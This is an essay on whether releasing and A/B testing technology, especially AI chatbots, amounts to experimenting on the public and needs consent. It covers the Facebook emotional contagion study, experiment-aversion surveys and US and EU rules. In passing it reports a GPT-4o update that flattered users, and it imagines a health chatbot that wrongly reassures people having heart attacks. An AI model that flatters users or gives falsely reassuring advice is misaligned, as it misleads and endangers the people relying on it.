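A broader definition does cover a company that releases a product without studying its effects. In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the main principle for judging it. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer later wrote about "real-world experiments", emphasizing risks that nobody can predict. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) gives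 the clearest definition, calling a technology experimental if there is too little operational experience with it for anyone to readily judge its social benefits and risks. Introducing it is then a social experiment, because people often find out what it does only once it is in use.

Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer and camera, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a known design would not be. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience of storing nuclear waste, which must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

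Van de Poel starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, called the control dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what its social effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it so heavily that changing it is difficult. Many ethicists have responded by trying to forecast better, but Van de Poel thinks forecasts will always miss something and can distract people with thrilling but unlikely scenarios. He would rather introduce technologies gradually, monitor their effects, and change them as people learn more. He considers a launch an experiment even when nobody planned it as one, and thinks the remaining choice is whether to run it responsibly.

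A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, applies the idea to Apple's iPhone. When Steve Jobs presented the phone in January 2007, it had the potential to greatly change society, and many of its effects were impossible to predict. If he had been launching a cancer drug, the chapter argues, the public would have insisted on a decade of trials. The comparison is only partly fair. Drug trials work because most of a drug's effects show up in the patients who take it. A trial of a few thousand iPhones in 2006 could have shown whether the phone distracted its owners, but not what happens when nearly everyone has one, so it couldn't have replaced the experiment on society.

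By van de Poel's definition, the health chatbot becomes a social experiment when it leaves the laboratory, whether in the staged release or the full launch. The A/B test is also one, because the new chatbot is unfamiliar. A comparison of two button colours would not be, because everyone knows roughly what a button does, though it would still be an experiment in the social scientist's sense. The broad definition therefore leaves out some tests that the stricter one includes.

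AI also makes it hard to say when a product has stopped being experimental. People had been using ChatGPT for more than two years when OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, but that experience had not prepared the company for the update's flattery. If developers keep replacing the model inside a product, even people who know the product well may hardly know the current model.

### Claims that AI companies are experimenting on the public

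Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation" in her essay *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She traces this to software companies' move from separate releases to "continual beta", in which a product is never finished and the company watches people use it in real time. She also describes organisations testing biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and families who live rent-free in return for being subjects in a permanent marketing experiment.

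Writing about generative AI, Taylor says that students already use ChatGPT to cheat in exams and that lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that do not exist. She objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the subjects of an experiment "being conducted across society". She wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include "digitally enabled and data-driven forms of testing".

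Her examples fit different definitions. The families in free housing are research subjects on almost any definition, although they receive something in exchange. Companies that keep a product in continual beta are intervening and measuring. Student cheating was a side effect of ChatGPT's release, which OpenAI did not undertake to study cheating, so it belongs to an experiment only in van de Poel's broad sense. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can ask users for consent before it runs a test on them, but it can't ask everyone whom their use of the product will later affect, such as a judge who receives a brief citing invented cases.

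Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, made a similar charge in a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, he described everyone alive as "guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" run by about a dozen people. He complained mainly about oversight, saying that aircraft makers, builders and drug companies must show independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of the evaluation of their own systems.

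Bengio's argument does not really depend on whether a release is an experiment. Aircraft need certification because they can crash, whether or not anyone learns anything from flying them. He proposed independent oversight and a coalition of countries that would steer AI for the public benefit. He did not ask for individual consent.

The word does fit what he said in one respect, because no one knows much about the risks. Radar Digital also reports on the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company acknowledges there that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without adequate safeguards, and that its safety measures may not prevent them all. Companies have to warn investors in a prospectus of things that may never happen, so this is not a forecast. But van de Poel's definition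 depends on whether experience has already shown a technology to be safe, and a company that writes such a warning can hardly claim that it has.

### Can there be an experiment that nobody controls?

Kroes denies that introducing a new technology is an experiment in the scientific sense. In an ordinary experiment, he argues, the investigator stands outside the system she studies. She decides what it consists of, keeps it the same until the experiment ends, and controls how it interacts with its surroundings. Field experiments relax the last condition. An agricultural researcher may want her crops to face real weather, but she still chooses the crop and can end the trial.

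Large technologies depend on people and institutions as well as hardware. An electricity network needs laws, billing and insurance, and its operators may go on strike or depart from a protocol for moral reasons. People inside the network keep changing parts of it to suit their own purposes. The network as a whole may also behave in ways that controlling each part could not prevent, with blackouts an often-cited example. Nobody can therefore control the network from outside. Developers also tend to redesign a technology while introducing it. Kroes points out that this changes the thing under study, so that it is no longer clear "what is learned about what".

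After the health chatbot's launch, some doctors might start asking patients what it had told them, a hospital might build it into its booking system, and the company might update the model twice. If fewer people then came to the emergency department, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

This is a good objection to calling a full launch a scientific experiment. It is much weaker against an A/B test, where the company decides who gets which version, keeps both versions fixed and can stop within minutes. People are also in more danger from a technology that nobody can steer or stop than from a well-run trial. Kroes himself mentions the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster as an experiment that got out of control. He concludes only that we should be cautious about transferring principles such as informed consent to new technologies, not that the public deserves less protection.

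A related objection is that an experiment needs a question, and a company may launch a product with no question in mind except whether it will sell. But as Kroes notes, scientists also run exploratory experiments, with no theory to guide them, to see what happens. A precise hypothesis therefore can't be essential. It seems more reasonable to require that somebody look at the results, and most AI companies collect a great deal of data on how people use their products.

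Another problem with the broad definition is that almost anything can satisfy it. Van de Poel traces the idea back to the philosopher John Dewey, who regarded introducing a public policy as a kind of experiment, and to Chicago sociologists who saw the whole city as a laboratory. According to the engineering chapter, being experimental is a matter of degree, and even a new bridge may be experimental to some extent. If a new bridge, a new tax and a teacher's first week at a school are all experiments, calling something an experiment isn't enough to show that it needs consent.

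Defenders of the broad definition can reply that they mean only technologies whose effects could be large and are very uncertain, which excludes the teacher and most bridges. But then the size and uncertainty of the effects justify the scrutiny, and critics of AI companies could argue from these without calling a release an experiment. Van de Poel is willing to call launches experiments, but he does not conclude that each person must consent. He thinks it is often impossible to identify everyone affected, and that the information they would need to decide may not exist yet. He prefers to ask what the broader principles behind medical ethics, including respect for autonomy, require of a new technology.

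### Why should learning from an act make it need more permission?

The A/B test is an experiment by most reasonable definitions, but it is not obvious why this should matter to the people in it. James Wilson and David Hunter (2010) use the term *research exceptionalism* for holding research to higher ethical standards than similar activities. A scientist usually needs an ethics committee's approval to interview people, while a journalist can ask them the same questions without it. Sven Ove Hansson (2011) found similar pairs of activities in fishing, traffic, urban planning, sport and business. He calls the difficulty of justifying the different treatment the *boundary problem* of research ethics.

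A cardiologist who prescribes one of two standard blood thinners out of habit needs only the patient's ordinary consent to treatment. If a computer picks between the same two drugs at random and the cardiologist records who has a stroke, she also needs a committee's approval and the patient's consent to research. The patient may face the same risks in both cases. But patients expect a doctor to choose treatment for their sake. Random assignment replaces her choice with a procedure that exists to help other people, and the patient ought to know about it. This explains the extra requirements better than the doctor's learning does, because good doctors learn from all their patients.

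This explanation does not carry over easily to software. Even before the A/B test, the company was choosing a version of the chatbot in its own interest rather than the best one for each user, so random assignment takes little away from anyone. One could infer that A/B tests need no special permission, or that companies should have to justify their ordinary product decisions more than they do now. The argument for more scrutiny is fairly strong for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because users are likely to assume that it gives them the best answer it can.

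### Mollen's search for a relevant difference

Mollen thinks the debate about exceptionalism has overlooked how much research gets no exceptional treatment. University scientists and others with public research money usually answer to a committee that they did not set up, cannot avoid and must obey. Companies often run their own ethics reviews or none at all, as do some public bodies. In 2020, for instance, Amnesty International criticised the Dutch police for trying out software that predicts who will commit crimes, or where, without a proper framework for oversight. Mollen considers whether any of four differences between regulated and unregulated research could justify treating them differently.

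Mollen disputes the idea that unregulated research is less dangerous, citing counterexamples such as an experimental self-driving car, operated by Uber, that killed a pedestrian. Regulated and unregulated research both include risky and harmless studies, but one group could still be riskier on average. If nearly all commercial tests concern things like the colour of a button, a regulator might sensibly exempt companies as a rule and make exceptions for dangerous tests. Still, sorting studies by risk would be simpler than sorting them by who employs the researcher, and ethics committees already sort by risk when they ask whether a study involves more than minimal risk. Mollen does not claim that regulation would have prevented the harms he lists, and says there is little evidence either way.

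The setting does not distinguish academics from companies either, because both work in streets, homes and online services. Some scholars hold that researchers may observe public behaviour without consent. Mollen replies that this is a reason to drop the duty to get consent in public places, for academics and companies alike, and that the researchers' other duties remain.

The two groups' aims also overlap. University scientists sometimes work towards commercial products, and companies sometimes try to solve social problems or satisfy their curiosity. Mollen accepts that an important goal may occasionally outweigh a requirement of research ethics, but he thinks this has to be shown case by case and can't justify a general exemption for one group.

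Mollen is least sure about professional roles. Doctors and lawyers have duties that other people lack, so university scientists might too. One suggested reason is that scientists must protect public trust in science, but it is unclear whether ethics rules increase that trust, and companies also need the public to trust their researchers. Another is that scientists spend public money. But public bodies also spend it on policy experiments, often without ethics review, and companies that test products in the real world rely on roads and other facilities that taxpayers maintain. He also dislikes the idea that a profession should have only the duties it has come to accept. Regulators would then demand most from the people most willing to comply, and medical researchers did not readily accept research ethics at first.

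Even so, he calls his argument on this point "somewhat inconclusive". He suspects that a researcher's duties should depend more on the activity of doing research than on the employer, but he leaves it to others to work that out. This gap is important because if a university researcher's role gives her special duties, a product manager who runs the same test may not share them, and the argument from consistency is weaker than it looks.

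### Regulatory arbitrage, and consistency in the other direction

Mollen has another argument, which does not depend on professional roles. Universities, companies and public bodies now often work together, and when only some of the partners face ethics rules, the others can do whatever the rules would forbid. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's activities to exploit inconsistent rules. If an ethics committee would not let university psychologists manipulate people without their consent, a company could run the manipulation and give the psychologists the results. They would then be analysing existing data, which may need no review, as Cornell University's review board decided about Facebook's study of its users' emotions. Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of planning it that way, but others could do so deliberately.

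If only work that aims at generalizable knowledge needs review, an AI company can avoid review without an outside partner by describing a test as product improvement and keeping the results private. Users run the same risk, and outsiders cannot learn from the test or criticise it. A definition that depends less on the researcher's stated purpose would be harder to evade.

The argument from arbitrage shows that researchers can avoid ethics review under the present arrangement, but not that the stricter rules are the right ones. If review does little for the subjects of harmless studies, they lose little when researchers avoid it. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2015), writing about research on social media, believes the ethical case for regulating companies is at least as strong as the case for regulating academics. But if companies can do without consent and oversight, he writes, "we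 should be having a conversation about exempting academics, too".

Mollen agrees that both his arguments could be used to lower standards at universities instead of raising them in companies. He thinks the case for raising them is stronger, but refers readers to Hansson for it. Holding universities and companies to the same standard doesn't require the same level of protection for every study. Either could be allowed to compare button colours without asking anyone, but need permission before trying an unproven medical chatbot on people who are ill.

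## Comparing a test on some users with an untested release to all

A rule that requires consent for tests but not for releases makes it easier to release an unproven product to everyone than to test it on some users. Under such a rule, the health company would need users' consent to give its unproven chatbot to 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and compare them with 10,000 others. A rival could switch all its customers to an equally unproven chatbot overnight without asking anyone, because it would measure nothing and so would not be running a test. Far more people would then face the risk, and nobody would find out whether the chatbot harmed them. Companies might respond to the rule by testing less. This objection to applying medical consent rules to software is probably the hardest to answer, and it became well known because of a test on Facebook.

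### The Facebook emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows each user a selection of friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether people pick up emotions from what their friends write online. They published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

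Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Facebook then ran two experiments at the same time, hiding positive posts from some users and negative posts from others. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. The hidden posts stayed on friends' own pages, and private messages arrived as usual. Because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a matching share of posts at random.

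Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand than their control group, and 0.4 more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest of these differences was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. Kramer and his co-authors argued that an effect this small still mattered on a network of Facebook's size.

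The researchers measured words and inferred moods from them. A user who sees fewer cheerful posts may write less cheerfully to match her friends' tone without feeling any sadder. The study therefore doesn't establish that Facebook made anyone unhappy. It cannot rule out serious harm to a few people either, since such harm would barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of users.

Cornell's ethics committee decided that the project did not fall under its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for its own internal purposes. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study, so the two from Cornell had done more than look at results that Facebook already had. The researchers counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended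 the decision to publish on the grounds that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

By then the study had caused an outcry. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) quotes a *New York Times* writer who concluded that "to Facebook, we are all lab rats", and an article in *The Atlantic* that called the study a "secret mood manipulation experiment". Kramer apologised for the distress it had caused. Hancock thought asking users beforehand was unrealistic because online experiments are so common, and proposed telling them afterwards. Puschmann and Bozdag conclude that the controversy was less about the study's effects than about the unequal relationship between the scientists and people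 who did not know they were subjects.

### The A/B illusion

The American bioethicist Michelle Meyer thought much of the anger was confused. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she gave the name "A/B illusion" to the mistake of being more suspicious of a company that randomly assigns users to A or B than of one that gives everyone A without testing it. She argued that companies should test their products continuously and that testing is sometimes a moral obligation.

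Meyer and Chabris, in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, applied the argument to Facebook. When the company started, it gave people a radically new way to share their feelings, with unknown effects on their moods. Meyer later said in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that nobody had called for a federal investigation of that. According to Puschmann and Bozdag, Facebook's software chose about 300 items for the ordinary feed from an average of 1,500 available, and the company kept adjusting how it chose them. Users outside the experiment were therefore also seeing a filtered feed whose emotional effects were largely unknown.

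Meyer and Chabris also imagine a chief executive who wants her employees to save more for retirement. She considers sending them a letter saying how many colleagues of the same age save the maximum. If she sends it to everyone and savings rise, the cause may be the letter or a growing economy. She could find out by sending it to a random half and comparing the two halves. Telling employees about the comparison beforehand, as informed consent requires, would probably distort their choices and spoil the test. Many executives, afraid of angering staff, follow their intuition and send the same letter to everyone.

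Intuition about what will help users can be wrong. People condemned the education company Pearson for randomly assigning schools to versions of its teaching software with or without encouraging messages. The students who received no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had added the messages for everyone, few people would have complained, and the students would have had a worse product. *Terracotta*, a paper on software for classroom research, similarly argues that a teacher who tries something new with a whole class exposes students to the same risk of inferior teaching as a controlled experiment would, and then judges the result herself.

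The argument is an incomplete defence of the Facebook study. People who signed up in Facebook's early years chose to do so and could see roughly what they were joining, whereas users in the 2012 test had not chosen to take part and could not have noticed it. It is fairer to compare the test with changes Facebook made to existing users' feeds, which those users had not chosen either.

The experiment may also have intruded on users in a way an ordinary change would not. Felten (2015) argues in *Privacy and A/B Experiments* that manipulating the feeds affected users' privacy even though Facebook collected no new kinds of data. One plausible reason is that a company learns more about people by provoking a reaction than by watching what they would have done anyway.

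The argument also assumes that each version would be acceptable on its own, which was not true of some tests that made people angry. The dating site OkCupid told some pairs of users that they were a 90% match when its own algorithm had rated them at 20%. Few people would accept a dating site that lied to all its customers like this, so their objection to the test need not come from an illusion. Facebook's case is less clear, but users would probably also have objected if it had permanently hidden most of everyone's cheerful posts.

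### How people rate tests and untested policies

Controversies in the press are poor evidence of what most people think, because people who don't object rarely write to the press. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, therefore ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Most were Americans recruited online, and some were healthcare workers. The studies covered nine domains, including hospital safety, poverty relief and the design of self-driving cars. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

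In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters and thinks a safety checklist might help. One group of participants read that the director would print the checklist on every doctor's ID badge, and gave this an average rating of 3.93. A second group read that the director would hang it as a poster in every treatment room, and gave this 4.35. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, and gave this only 2.74, although every patient would get one of the two measures the other groups had approved of.

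The researchers found the same pattern in most of the other domains, but not for basic income. For self-driving cars, 28% of participants objected to the test, while 11.5% and 19% objected to the two policies it compared. Healthcare workers reacted to the medical scenarios much as the public did.

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Neither the scenarios about a test nor those about a policy for everyone mentioned consent, but 18% of those who rated a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who rated a policy. Of those who rated a test, 24% complained about experimenting on people or "playing with lives", compared with only one of the 791 who had read about an untested policy. Almost 10% assumed that the experts already knew what worked, or ought to, which makes an untested policy look safe and a test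 look incompetent.

People may also dislike leaving treatment to chance, which might explain the ratings. The researchers tried to rule this out with a scenario about a walk-in clinic where some doctors always prescribe one blood-pressure drug and others always prescribe another, so a patient's drug already depends on which doctor is free. The gap between the ratings shrank by about 30% but did not disappear.

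### The dispute over the worst version

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) reply in *Experimentation Aversion* that people could give these ratings without disliking experiments. Suppose a restaurant serves each diner either a dairy dessert or one with peanuts, chosen at random. If 30% of diners cannot digest dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, each dessert alone is a problem for 30%, but the random choice is a problem for 60%, even if nobody minds the randomness itself. Each person's rating of a test should therefore be compared with their rating of the version they like least.

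Meyer's participants had each rated only one decision, so nobody knew which version any of them liked least. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated those preferences for seven of the nine domains by pairing ratings from different people, using a new survey of 99 people to judge how closely one person's two ratings would agree. The tests averaged 3.48 and the least-liked versions 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared. This agreed with what the same team found in six studies of corporate experiments, published as *Critical Condition*. Participants in those studies who accepted all the policy changes also accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception and lack of consent.

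In the two remaining domains, the hospital checklist and the blood-pressure drugs, the critics objected to the wording. The hospital director evidently knows of two ways to save lives and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason, but only in the version where the director runs a test. Likewise, the doctor seems unsure how to treat his patients only in the version where he runs a drug trial.

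Meyer's team did not accept that its analysis was at fault. It thought the critics had combined some of the old data with new data and reached a different conclusion. Heck, Chabris and colleagues gave a better answer in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020). They asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test, which made the pairing unnecessary.

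| Scenario | Average rating of the test | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.33 | 3.63 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.47 | 3.86 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.17 | 3.65 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.62 | 3.31 | 42% | 31% |

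In four of the five scenarios, participants on average rated the test below even the policy they liked less. About a quarter of all participants called the test inappropriate but not either policy, a result the dessert example cannot explain. The effect reappeared for genetic testing and retirement plans, where the re-analysis had removed it. The new design doesn't address the complaint about wording, as Dietvorst and colleagues had pointed out in advance. People also disagreed more than the averages suggest, and a majority ranked the drug trial best of the three options.

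The self-driving car scenario, the one closest to AI, was the exception. Participants rated the test in that scenario above the policy they liked less, and Heck and colleagues could not explain why.

Later replications have not ended the argument. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, describes seven studies with 5,200 participants. One repeated an original study exactly and reached the same result, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. The other six varied the wording, the countries and the recruitment method, and did not find a general aversion. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that Mažar's team changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Participants who had to rate several hospitals on six scales each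 may also have stopped paying attention.

In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the test below both policies, while 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was weakest, and not statistically significant, for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. Perhaps people accept testing more readily when it is obvious that nobody knows the answer. Mažar's team continued the dispute in *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024), which discusses what it means for a phenomenon to generalise.

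The evidence suggests that many people dislike some tests more than either of the policies being compared, and that their reaction depends heavily on the subject and the wording. It is a poor guide to how people would judge tests of AI systems, because the replications concern medicine and public health, and the direction of the self-driving car results depends on whether participants saw one option or all three.

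### Does a test need consent if a launch does not?

Surveys cannot settle whether a company may test its products on people without asking. Most people may be mistaken if they object to harmless tests, as Meyer thinks, and a test may wrong the people in it even if nobody objects. Vogt and colleagues also mention separate work where many people objected to medical experiments even when told that the researchers would obtain consent. If that finding is right, asking for consent would not remove all objections, but that is no reason to stop asking.

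Meyer's ethical argument does not depend on the surveys. It begins with the claim that when neither A nor B is objectionable or clearly better, assigning people to them at random is no worse than giving everyone A without testing it. This seems right, at least where one of the two would have been introduced anyway, because each person in the test gets something the company could otherwise have given to all its users.

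But to conclude that the test needs no consent, one must also assume that the company could have launched A to everyone without consent. That is easy to accept for a checklist on a badge, but it is in dispute for a chatbot that advises people with chest pain whether to go to hospital. Meyer and colleagues do not assume it in general, and write that it is "often perfectly reasonable" to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy on us. Meyer also notes that society already treats new drugs and medical devices differently, because it has decided that their risks call for careful trials on small groups first.

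The comparison can also be used to argue against untested launches. Suppose the health company would wrong 10,000 people by trying the chatbot on them without asking, because it might give them dangerous advice. If a test is no worse than an untested launch, then launching the chatbot to every user without asking must be at least as wrong. Someone who accepts Meyer's comparison could therefore either relax the rules for tests or tighten them for launches. The choice depends on whether we trust our tolerance of launches more than our discomfort with secret tests.

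Meyer found that some participants approved of untested policies because they assumed the experts knew what they were doing. If people accept AI products for the same reason, their acceptance is weak evidence that releasing those products untested is permissible, and a defender of tests without consent should not rely on it.

The comparison also does not apply to some tests. If the health company would otherwise have kept its old app, the test exposes 10,000 people to a risk they would not have faced. The same is true if the company gives some users a version it expects to be worse, to measure the damage. Meyer and colleagues accept that many ethicists would call a trial unethical if it assigned people to a treatment already known to be worse than what they could get elsewhere.

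Asking for consent can ruin a test's results, as it would with the retirement letter. But Grimmelmann, whom Puschmann and Bozdag quote, answers that informed consent "would never be viable" if researchers could set it aside for this reason. Medical researchers face the same problem, because volunteers may differ from other patients, and they still have to ask. Asking also does less damage to some tests than to others. The health company could tell users that it was comparing two chatbots without telling them which one they had, and still learn which gave safer advice.

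### Asking more of full releases

If the problem with consent rules is that they burden companies that test changes but not those that release them untested, regulators could extend the rules instead of dropping them. They might require a company to meet conditions at least as strict for releasing a change to everyone as for testing it on some users. The company would then gain nothing by skipping the test. The requirement would depend on how dangerous the change might be and how little anyone knew about it.

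This would not mean treating every product as a permanent experiment, because a good test removes some of the uncertainty before launch. Patients can take an approved drug without joining a trial, although their doctors still need their consent to treatment. Research rules look unfair to testers mainly when we compare a test with an untested launch, and more reasonable when we compare it with a product already shown to be safe.

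Meyer would probably reply that this is unworkable. She thinks rules that demand evidence of safety beforehand do not exist for the vast majority of innovations and could not feasibly exist. She is surely right about new fonts and reminder letters. A company that had to ask permission for each of them would either stop improving its product or stop telling anyone about the changes. But a company could also test these changes without asking, so the requirement would not make launching them any harder. It would matter for the much smaller number of changes that could seriously hurt someone.

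A duty to test would not be enough on its own. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on the design of A/B tests, points out that a positive average can hide groups whom the product is harming. The health chatbot might give most users quicker and better advice while wrongly reassuring a few who were having heart attacks. Users' approval would not reveal this, just as it did not reveal the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The health company would have to decide beforehand which harms to look for and which users were most likely to suffer them, then check those users separately. It could also release the chatbot in stages, starting with volunteers who knew it was unproven.

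## Finding out which rules apply

In the United States, the rules on consent to research depend mostly on who pays for a study and who carries it out. In the European Union (EU), they depend on what kind of AI system a company wants to test and whether the system is already on sale. The health company might therefore need no one's permission to run its chatbot trial in most American states. For the same trial, it might need an ethics committee's approval in Maryland, and a regulator's approval and every subject's consent in the EU.

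### Who pays and who does the work

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. HHS based its regulations largely on the Belmont Report, and in 1991 another 14 federal departments and agencies adopted the core of them. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* has the current text online.

In effect, the rule is a condition of federal funding. A university that takes a federal grant to study medical chatbots must get its IRB's approval and, unless the board waives it, the subjects' consent. The health company is paying for its own test, so it has no such duty, however dangerous the chatbot may be. Even with a federal grant, it could call the test product improvement rather than research. Most company testing falls outside the rule for both reasons.

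Working with a university may change this. Many universities send all their studies on people to an IRB, whoever pays, so a professor who helped design the trial would probably have to apply for approval. But a study can easily end up without this review, as the Facebook study did at Cornell.

Some states go further. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on people to follow the federal rules, even if the federal government is not involved in the study. In 2014 Grimmelmann and another law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, wrote to the state's attorney general arguing that Facebook and OkCupid had broken this law. Their argument is plausible for Facebook, which published its results in a scientific journal. It would be harder to make against a company that kept its results private, because Maryland appears to have adopted the federal definition of research along with the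 federal rules. California's law on experimental subjects covers only medical experiments, such as those that use a drug or device on someone, so it would not apply to most chatbots.

### What the product is for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has its own research rules in a different part of the federal code, as Penn State notes. These rules cover clinical trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them, so a drug maker cannot avoid asking for consent by turning down public money.

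Software counts as a medical device, with some exceptions, if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The health company would probably come under the FDA's rules if it promoted its chatbot as a way to recognise heart attacks. If it offered the same chatbot as a source of general health information, it probably would not, although people with chest pain would ask it the same questions. Whether the company must ask for consent would then depend on what it chooses to claim the product is for.

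### A failed bill on behavioural experiments

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2014 to investigate a Facebook experiment, according to Augusta Free Press. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law. Warner and Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, later proposed a bill that would have required large companies to get consent for such experiments.

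*Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2023) describes the version of the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act introduced in July 2023. The bill would have applied to platforms with more than 100 million monthly users. It would have barred them from dividing users into groups for a behavioural experiment without informed consent, and a clause in a general contract would not have counted as consent. Platforms would also have had to disclose their behavioural and psychological experiments to users and the public at least every 90 days, and set up an internal review board.

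The bill would have covered the Facebook study and probably the A/B tests of the largest chatbot makers. It would not have covered Chai Research's tests unless the company's app had passed the 100 million threshold. Meyer's objection also applies to the bill, because a platform would have needed consent to show two groups of users different feeds but not to change everyone's feed at once. The bill would also have limited such changes by banning designs that impair users' choices in order to obtain their consent or data, and designs intended to make people under 17 use a product compulsively.

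The DETOUR Act never became law. According to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, the 2023 bill went to a committee the day the senators introduced it and died there on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended.

### Consumer protection

American companies that test AI on users still have to obey the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

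People cannot easily avoid a risk that nobody has told them about, so the unfairness test gives companies a reason to disclose dangerous experiments, but it does not require them to obtain consent. A secret experiment that injures nobody would not be unfair. The Facebook study would be a weak case for unfairness because its average effects were tiny. The health company would be at greater legal risk if it knew that its chatbot sometimes told people having heart attacks to stay at home and did not disclose this.

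The FTC is now using these powers against AI developers. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

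A subpoena does not mean that a company has broken the law. Whatever the FTC concludes, it began investigating after the incidents, whereas an ethics committee reviews a study before anyone can be hurt.

### The European consent rule for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act has a consent rule specifically for tests of AI. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, regardless of who pays for the test or whether the company plans to publish the results. These systems fall into two groups. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, covers sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring borrowers, assessing asylum claims and deciding which emergency patients need care first. The second is AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

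The health company's chatbot could be high-risk if the company intended it to sort emergency patients, or if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A companion chatbot like Chai's is not on the high-risk list, so the consent rule would not apply to a test of how to keep its users talking.

Article 60 of the Act governs tests in "real world conditions" before a system goes on sale. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. A company must first submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices product safety. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An American IRB's failure to reply does not count as approval. The Act leaves in place any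 ethics review that other laws require.

The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have suitable protection. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. An employer testing recruitment software could meet this condition by having a person reconsider everyone the software rejected. The condition is harder to meet for the health chatbot, because nobody can reverse its advice once a patient has acted on it.

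If the test causes a serious incident, the company must report it. It must also reduce the danger at once or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The company is liable for any damage under ordinary EU and national law, so a subject who agrees to take part keeps her right to compensation.

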